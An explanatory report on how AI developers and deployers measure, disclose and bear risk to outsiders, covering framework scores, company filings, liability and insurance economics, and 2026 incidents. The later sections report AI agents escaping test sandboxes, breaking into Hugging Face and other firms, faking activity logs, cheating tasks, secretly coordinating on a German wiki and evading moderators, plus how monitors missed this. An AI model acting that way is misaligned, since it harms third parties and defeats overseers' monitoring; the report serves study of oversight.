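Alert counts are informative only if the monitor's accuracy stays the same. Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions in a month and the monitor catches 60% of them, giving 600 alerts. The company then improves the monitor to catch 90%, while harmful actions fall to 800. Alerts rise to 720, which looks like a deterioration even though outsiders are safer. If the monitor got worse instead, alerts could fall while harmful actions increased.

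A monitor may also record an agent's action without recording the damage. For example, it could log that the freight company's agent sent thousands of requests to a warehouse's server, but not that the server crashed or what the warehouse lost. OpenAI's governance framework lists other ways to learn of an incident, including employees, users, external reporting forms, regulators and the press. An outsider can use some of these, but must first know that an AI agent was involved and which company built it.

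Campos and colleagues suggest that developers could set some risk thresholds on real harm after release, such as the number of cybersecurity incidents that language models cause. If incidents passed the threshold, the company would have to add safeguards, even if its tests had predicted low risk. Outsiders' losses would then directly affect the company's decisions, but only if someone traced the incidents to the model.

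### Grading the frameworks

In an evaluation completed in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a researcher scored the company from 0 to 100% according to how fully its framework covered the practice, and two others reviewed the scores. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

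| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

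A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54%. This suggests that the low scores are partly a matter of choice, although some of the missing practices do not yet exist for AI.

The gaps are largest where the definitions of severe harm should connect to the indicators. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, so none had said how likely a disaster killing thousands of people would have to be before it became unacceptable. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable limit on safeguard failures (the researchers' example is a jailbreak success rate below 1%). Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for tracking external changes, such as attackers becoming more skilled, and nine scored 10% or less for monitoring for new kinds of risk after release.

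Even a measurable threshold gives little protection if the company can remove it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer included those thresholds.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, Anthropic's own release would add little risk. That may be true of each release, but outsiders face the combined risk. If one company's release creates a 2% annual chance of catastrophe and five others each add 0.5 percentage points, the total is 4.5%, even though each of the five can accurately say it added little.

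The scores are a limited guide to safety, because nobody has shown that companies with higher scores cause less harm. They measure what companies have written down, so a careless company with a detailed document would score higher than a careful one with a vague document. SaferAI designed the criteria, did the scoring and helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it also considered practices outside the frameworks.

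The documents have changed too. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the evaluation covered, and OpenAI has added a governance framework. According to eWeek, OpenAI was preparing another version of its *Preparedness Framework* in August, after acknowledging that the original, written largely in 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

### Capability tests as early warnings

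Ziosi and colleagues argue that emerging safety practices for the most capable AI often do not fit established risk management and may undermine it. The SaferAI papers argue that a company with no explicit risk tolerance still accepts some risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

A developer could reply that a capability test is a better early warning than a count of incidents. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra supports this. Before release, the model performed well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first. Throughout this period, a count of attacks carried out with Astra would have been zero because the public did not have it yet.

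The reply also fits Hopkins's advice to move back along the chain of causes until there is something to count. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test on AISI's network and GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12, a change too large to be luck. By contrast, BP's injury rate would not have changed if the pressure in the Macondo well had doubled.

A precise probability of catastrophe would also be partly guesswork. The US nuclear regulator bases its estimates on a detailed model of each plant, but no comparable model exists for everything people might do with an AI system. A figure such as 1% a year could therefore look more reliable than it is.

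But a capability test triggers a warning only when a model crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity. If the next model is twice as dangerous, it will get the same rating. From then on, only tests of safeguards and behaviour or monitoring of real use could reveal a change in the risk to outsiders.

Those measures can worsen. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and it adjusted what they refuse before describing the problem in their system card. The tests detected the problem, as they should, but they had no limit fixed in advance from which outsiders could tell how much resistance the models could lose before OpenAI had to hold them back. The company's Preparedness Framework requires it to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable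 model before release. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

A company could set a limit on safeguard failures without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. For example, it could commit to withholding a model if skilled attackers broke its biological safeguards in more than a stated share of attempts, and to repeating the test after each update. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as many engineering limits are at first, but people outside the company could see whether the company had kept to it.

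## What do companies that use AI record as AI risk?

If the freight company tracks the danger from its booking agent at all, it probably uses a risk register, an internal list that gives each risk a likelihood and a cost. People outside the company can't read the register, so researchers study what companies acknowledge in public.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech research group searched the public documents of 200 large listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. They took the world's 100 largest companies by market value and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. The 539 documents included an annual report from every company, along with sustainability reports, AI policies and similar material. A language model labelled the relevant passages, and a human reviewer decided whether each company had acknowledged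 each risk. A company only had to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant, not describe a response to it.

Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of eight percentage points. Companies in the top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks, and those in the top 1,000 an average of 1.1.

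The researchers compared these results with their earlier survey of 272 experts, who had rated how likely each risk was to cause severe harm by 2030, how vulnerable each industry was to it, and how responsible each kind of company was for addressing it.

Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts considered most severe. The correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged two of the risks that experts ranked among the most severe, which were that AI might concentrate power in a few hands and that developers might neglect safety as they race one another. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a supermarket, for example, has little influence over a race between AI laboratories.

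Each additional point of vulnerability, on a five-point scale, raised the chance that a top-100 company acknowledged a risk by about seven percentage points. But companies in "extremely vulnerable" industries still failed to acknowledge the risk 77% of the time. Companies that the experts judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

The vulnerability ratings described how much an industry would suffer from a risk, while the responsibility ratings took into account how far a company causes the harm and how well it could prevent it. Companies therefore tended to acknowledge risks that could hurt them, but showed no such tendency for risks they could impose on others. The finding on responsibility is less exact because it rests on a visual comparison, while the finding on vulnerability has a statistical estimate.

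### Results for deployers

Deployers in the top 100 acknowledged an average of 3.0 risks, compared with 8.1 for developers of general-purpose models. In the top 1,000, the estimated averages are 1.2 for deployers and 5.7 for developers. The deployer figures are close to the overall averages because 96 of the top 100 companies deploy AI. Many of those companies also build it.

The table covers the top 100. Responsibility is the experts' average rating out of 5.

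| Risk | Developers' responsibility | Developers acknowledging | Deployers' responsibility | Deployers acknowledging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 4.6 | 85% | 4.3 | 43% |
| Loss of privacy | 4.6 | 69% | 4.3 | 27% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 4.7 | 69% | 4.3 | 16% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 4.8 | 62% | 4.1 | 34% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4.9 | 31% | 4.1 | 4% |
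| AI that acts against human goals | 4.9 | 15% | 3.8 | 2% |
| Interactions between AI agents | 4.7 | 8% | 4.7 | 1% |

The experts gave deployers the most responsibility for risks from interactions between AI agents. For example, fifty freight companies' agents could all compete for the same delivery slots and overwhelm the warehouse. Only one of the top 100 companies acknowledged this type of risk.

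The last three rows overstate how often deployers acknowledge those risks. All seven acknowledgements in these rows came from the 13 companies that develop general-purpose models, and the other 87 companies acknowledged none of the three risks.

### Disclosure and management

A company may manage a risk well without mentioning it in public, or mention it and do nothing. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported some measure to reduce AI risk, but rarely linked it to a particular risk. Only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging a risk.

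The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed on a stock exchange. It also mostly reflects a single period, because the researchers collected most documents in January and February 2026. They invited companies to submit corrections in June, but only 16 replied.

The study also doesn't separate risks to the company from risks to third parties, because it recorded which risks a company mentioned but not whom the company expected them to hurt. It records the same risk for a bank that fears criminals will use AI to break into its systems and for a developer that fears its model will help criminals break into banks.

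### Annual filings are for investors

In the United States, listed companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing called a 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

The researchers then read the AI risk statements of 50 companies. On average, a filing had 11 sentences about legal risks such as new regulations and lawsuits, eight about competition, five about wider problems for society, and two about reputation. Some of the sentences about problems for society also described threats to the company. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that cyberattacks would become more frequent and severe as attackers adopted AI. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities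 or interactions between AI agents.

The filings focus on the company because the law requires it to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold its shares. Harm to outsiders belongs in the filing only if it could also cost the company a significant amount. Like ISO 31000, the filings therefore judge events by their effect on the organisation. The threshold also rises with the size of the company, so a loss that would bankrupt a warehouse operator might be too small to matter to Amazon's investors.

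Some harm to other people becomes a cost to the company and so appears in its filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation.

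In November 2024, Google's chatbot told a user, a student, to die. That month, changes to Google's search engine also harmed third parties by cutting traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned in its filings of the type of harm the student suffered, but not the type the news outlets suffered.

Companies that only deployed the AI system had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss problems specific to AI.

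The researchers also looked at whom the filings described as victims. In 951 cases, the company disclosed the type of risk before or after the incident. In 525 of those, at least one passage named people or organisations that the AI might harm, and in 365 the passages named only the company. The passages named the company as the only victim in 245 of the 383 cases that involved the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems.

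Disclosure is improving, though unevenly. The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it has stayed at 96% since the start of 2024. The incidents come largely from press reports, so the figures leave out harm that no journalist noticed. The figures also make the filings look more informative than they are, because an incident counts as disclosed if filings mention the same broad type of risk.

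Companies seldom report the incidents themselves, and did so for only 33 of the 1,901. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, followed 307 incidents at 21 US companies through a year of later filings and, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, found that the companies specifically disclosed 1.3% of them. In Britain, Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, found passages about actual harm from AI in only seven of 9,821 annual reports. They think this reflects where companies report incidents rather than how often incidents happen.

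### Impact assessments

An impact assessment starts with the people a system might affect. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives voluntary guidance on assessing the effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and society. A freight company that followed it would have reason to ask how its agent could affect warehouses as well as its own deliveries.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar assessment compulsory for some deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must identify the groups of people their use of the system is likely to affect and the specific harms those people might suffer, then notify a regulator of the results. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, as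 Saeri and colleagues mention.

This requirement corrects the focus on the company only for certain uses and harms. It concerns people's fundamental rights, so it would apply more easily to someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's model than to a warehouse that lost its order records. It would probably not cover an agent that books deliveries at all.

An assessment can also describe an outsider's loss accurately without changing the company's decision. The company might accept that its agent could cost other businesses millions and still find that it would spend more on preventing the damage than it would save.

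### The loss missing from the risk register

Suppose the freight company's agent can log in to other businesses' systems, and there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker will take control of it. Such a breach would cost the company $2 million and outsiders $8 million.

| Who bears the loss | Loss from a breach | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The freight company | $2 million | $20,000 |
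| Outsiders | $8 million | $80,000 |
| Everyone | $10 million | $100,000 |

The company records the risk at $20,000 in its risk register. A safeguard that would remove the risk costs $50,000 a year, so the company rejects it and saves $30,000. Society would have been $50,000 better off with the safeguard. The company's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the outsiders' loss, which is an externality.

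Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, includes this problem in a mathematical model of a company that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. If the company's expected loss is L, then

total expected loss = (1 + e) × L

where e is the outsiders' loss divided by the company's. For the freight company, e is 8 ÷ 2 = 4, and the total is 5 × $20,000 = $100,000.

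In the model, wider deployment gives attackers more ways in, and more capable AI does more damage after a breach. The chance of a breach is

p = a ÷ (a + d)

where a is the extent of deployment and d is spending on security. Once losses are high enough to justify such spending, the company chooses a level that makes p inversely proportional to the square root of the potential loss. Someone who counted everyone's losses would multiply the potential loss by 1 + e and therefore want a breach probability √(1 + e) times lower. With e = 4, the company accepts a probability about 2.2 times as high as would be best for society.

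Choi also uses the model to estimate how much AI the company should deploy. In an illustration for financial services, with e set at 1, the company chooses a deployment level of 1.84 on the model's scale. The best level for society is about 0.53 if a planner can also set the security budget, but 0.26 if a regulator can limit deployment but not set that budget. The second level is lower because the company still spends too little on protection. Choi therefore favours rules that contain the damage, such as restricting what an AI system can access, over caps on deployment.

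These figures are not estimates for real banks. The model describes one company in a single period, and its attackers do not adapt. It assumes that more capable AI comes with broader access to the company's systems because the company's controls have not kept up. It also leaves out the possibility that AI improves the company's defences.

The most important assumption for third parties is that their losses are a fixed multiple, e, of the company's. In the earlier warehouse example, the freight company lost $5,000 and the warehouse lost $400,000, so e was 80. If the company had lost nothing, no value of e could have produced the warehouse's loss.

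The multiplier can also overstate the benefit of a safeguard that protects only the company. Suppose the freight company backs up its own data better, which halves its loss from a breach to $1 million but leaves the outsiders' loss unchanged. With e still at 4, the formula gives a total loss of $5 million, although the real total is $9 million. A risk register would avoid both errors by listing the outsiders' loss on a separate line and adding it to the company's.

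### Liability, fines and insurance

If the freight company had to compensate outsiders in full, its expected loss would be $100,000 and it would buy the $50,000 safeguard. Partial compensation could be enough. If the company pays a share s of the outsiders' losses, its expected loss is

$20,000 + s × $80,000

The company's expected loss exceeds $50,000 when s is above 37.5%, or $3 million of the $8 million. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses because most cannot trace the breach to the company, the expected loss is $40,000, so the company still rejects the safeguard.

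Negligence law can take outsiders' losses into account even when an industry does not. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. This was common practice, but the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of the duty of care. By the same reasoning, a company that refused to spend $50,000 to prevent an expected loss of $100,000 would probably be negligent. If the safeguard cost $150,000, leaving it out could be reasonable, and the outsiders would still face an expected loss of $80,000 a year.

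The rules for AI remain uncertain, and the EU dropped a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025. Company filings offer indirect evidence that liability affects what companies disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies often failed to disclose the risk of fraud, such as scam advertisements that use faked videos. They attribute this partly to US law, which largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

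A fine can give a company the same incentive to prevent harm as having to pay compensation. The freight company would buy the safeguard if it expected a breach to lead to more than $3 million in fines and damages combined. Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but that maximum applies only to practices the Act bans. A fine also doesn't repay the warehouse unless the law directs the money to it.

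Insurance could make a company pay for a distant risk every year. Suppose the company is fully liable, and an insurer charges $120,000 without the safeguard and $20,000 with it. The company would spend $50,000 on the safeguard to save $100,000 in premiums. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives an example from commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to make improvements such as new roofs.

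Insurance gives the company a financial reason to buy the safeguard only if the premium depends on it. If the insurer charged every freight company $60,000 regardless of its precautions, buying the safeguard would not lower the premium, and insurance would weaken the effect of liability. The policy also has to cover claims by outsiders. If it covered only the company's own losses, the premium would reflect only the $20,000 already in the risk register.

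Insurers may find AI risk hard to price. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that many AI systems reach their decisions in ways that are difficult to see, and that many companies rely on the same underlying models. A single flaw in one of these models could therefore produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

Even full liability can fail to make a company guard against a catastrophe, because the company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $8 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected loss is $800,000 a year. If the company can pay at most $100 million before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and it would again reject a $50,000 safeguard. If the law required it to carry $1 billion of liability insurance, the expected claims would be $100,000 a year. The safeguard would then be worth buying if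 the insurer charged accurately for those claims, although victims would still be $7 billion short after a catastrophe.

The US nuclear industry has a similar gap. Kierans and colleagues explain that a 1957 law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance the industry can get. This helps victims receive money quickly, but an accident could cause much more damage than the cap covers.

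## Has AI harmed outsiders without the measures in use showing it?

The freight company's breach is invented, but in 2026 AI models did break into the systems of several outside organisations. None of these break-ins is known to have killed or injured anyone, so they can only show whether the measures in use detect smaller harm to outsiders, not whether a measure has hidden a catastrophe.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

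In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents were looking for answers to the test and exchanged tips on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

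The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another, unnamed service.

The table combines the dates that OpenAI and Axios give.

| 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
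| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the board | Staff on call let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service | Staff closed a security hole and rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed |
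| 10–12 July | No alert in the published timeline | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion without OpenAI's help, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack days later, while investigating an intrusion into its own network. The outage in early July had also harmed OpenAI. Staff repaired the damage, but did not yet understand that the same agents could endanger other people.

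The test score could not have revealed the break-in, because an agent that broke into Hugging Face's servers could get the same score as one that did not. Many of the agents had already found an answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, and attacking Hugging Face did nothing to improve their results.

OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company had concentrated this monitoring on internal use and the training runs it considered riskiest, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). BP left a similar gap when it applied its full procedure for major accidents only to the rigs it owned.

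OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received the alert on 27 June let the test continue.

The training records may have contained an earlier warning. When OpenAI later reviewed them, it found that agents had increasingly probed parts of their computing environment that they had no reason to touch for their tasks, and that unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. Both trends appeared during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and training had sometimes rewarded the probing. Hopkins recommends counting events of this kind, but it is unclear whether anyone was tracking either trend at the time.

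Outside investigators could not establish what OpenAI knew. The company let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examine the period from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. The account of what staff saw in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

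### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from doing research work that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new safety and security requirements.

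Harm to Hugging Face was only one reason for the longer pauses. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a different model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The immediate halt is better evidence that harm to an outsider can interrupt a developer's work, because it came before the finding about Astra. But by then agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own network, so the company had reasons of its own to stop.

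### Why the break-in fell outside California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

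1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

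The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is much the same as the one in OpenAI's governance framework. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

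Models outside their developer's control carried out the cyberattack on Hugging Face, but it injured nobody and no published figure for the damage is near $1 billion, so it does not fit any of the first three kinds. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

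The fourth kind is harder to rule out. KQED reports that the law excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed its tests to measure hacking. Mission Local, citing METR's report, writes that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Someone could argue that this was deception outside the exclusion, and that it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The state took the opposite view, which the words "materially increased" allow.

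Three of the four categories of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so the state could record no such incidents in a year when AI agents broke into dozens of companies. Process safety engineers use a lower threshold, counting a leak as a Tier 1 event if it leads to even a precautionary evacuation order.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, since officials who received thousands of minor reports might miss the important one. The danger comes when people treat the absence of reports as evidence of safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs to work on.

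Even a reportable incident might not become public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information about them, starting in 2027.

### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which they had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm providing the test environment.

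In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose login details Claude stole and used. In the last run, the model broke into a company's application but stopped after working out that the target was real.

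The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, so the evidence had been in its records for up to three months. The two affected organisations it had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed anything. A count of complaints would have been zero because the victims did not know about the incidents.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a rate so low that a behaviour test the size of Gray Swan's would almost certainly miss it. The rate comes from badly configured tests and can't be applied to Claude's ordinary use. Four of the six runs involved the same scenario, so they are closer to one accident repeated than to four separate accidents.

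Anthropic thinks checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the test logs as they came in would have exposed the problem sooner. Its own review showed in a day that it already had the data it needed.

### Harm that the tester saw first

Sometimes the organisation using a model learns of a problem before the developer does. The UK's AISI started a hacking test on 25 July that deliberately included internet access. Three days later its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They found 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest models from another laboratory, according to OpenAI (2026).

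AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity. Until then, any count OpenAI kept of events outside the company would have missed two. The harm seems to have been slight. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed, and it put attack code on the public internet, but the set-up did not work.

Irregular reported a more serious case on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had alerted it to the problem in its test environment. An OpenAI model had broken into a real website, mistaking it for a fictional target with the same name. Anthropic describes the same coincidence of names in its own case. Neither company identifies the victim, so the public can't tell whether both reports concern the same website.

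Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, again because of a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague. Weeks earlier, KQED had warned that the silence of Meta and other developers did not mean they had had no such incidents.

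Unlike the freight company, these testers were specialists who were watching for trouble and in contact with the developer.

### A message board on somebody else's website

DseWiki is a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In 2026 AI agents left roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents exchanged tips for cheating on the tasks OpenAI had set them, much as they did on the message board inside OpenAI's network.

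The people harmed were the site's volunteers and readers. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent showed the others how to reach a backup page. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, the posts overwhelmed the moderator, and the site was unavailable in September.

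The financial loss was probably tiny and nobody was hurt, so the event fell far below California's threshold. But the site's edit history was an extremely sensitive indicator, because at its old pace the wiki would have received one edit every six months. The Nightingale collective, an independent research group, uncovered the event by reconstructing the deleted pages from that history.

The wiki's moderators had no obvious place to report the takeover. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. When developers release a new model, SB 53 requires them to publish a way for people to contact them. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California through an online portal. A volunteer in Germany would have had to know that the portal existed, and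 the takeover of a wiki would not have qualified as a critical safety incident.

Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the public did. The agents had stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and the Nightingale researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters report but did not say when it had learned of it. It is also unknown how many similar cases the company had recorded by then. Fortune (2026) soon reported that researchers had found 12 more websites with traces of agents that seemed to be OpenAI's.

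The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, it is unclear whether a report was due, because the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki does not clearly fit either category.

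On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports covering the previous six months. The scheme could reveal events that fall below every legal threshold, but OpenAI still decides what to investigate and publish.

### Four reasons for the gap

The table sorts the cases by why a measure failed to register the harm, or registered it too late.

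| Reason | Case | What could have shown more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm below a legal threshold | Hugging Face and DseWiki, under SB 53 | A lower tier for break-ins that injure nobody |
| Non-users unaware of the harm or with no obvious way to report it | Anthropic's three victims; DseWiki | Routine searches of test logs; a known contact for outsiders |
| Harm seen by the deployer before the developer | The tests at AISI and Irregular | A deadline for telling the developer |
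| Warning seen and not acted on | Hugging Face, from late May | A rule for when to stop a test |

Only the last row resembles Texas City, where BP's own figures showed a growing number of leaks before the explosion. In both cases, the organisation had evidence that something was escaping but continued work until outsiders or workers were harmed. More than six weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access by OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face.

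The resemblance is imperfect. BP had an annual count that anyone could compare with the previous year's, whereas OpenAI had scattered observations that different people made and did not combine. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's managers took comfort from some other number, as BP's did. Poor communication between teams explains the published timeline at least as well as a misleading metric does.

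In the other three rows, the people who could have acted often lacked the information. Paying more attention to its indicators would not have helped Anthropic in May because, as far as outsiders can tell, none of them included the break-ins.

### What incident databases can add

Public databases collect reports of harm from AI, including harm that falls below legal thresholds. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that draws on news reports. It classed the takeover of DseWiki as an incident with actual harm, although the event did not meet California's definition and did not clearly meet the EU code's. Researchers can also use such databases to check companies' disclosures against events, as Allmendinger and colleagues did.

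Their entries can be unreliable. The OECD's database has at least three entries on DseWiki, with AI-written summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the incident to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the incident with the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who plotted these entries by year would see agents taking over websites in 2023, 2024 and 2026, although all of it happened in 2026.

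Two of the five entries describe Meta's break-in. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to the other company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Both could be true, but a researcher would rate the severity differently depending on which entry they relied on. The five entries describe three events in total.

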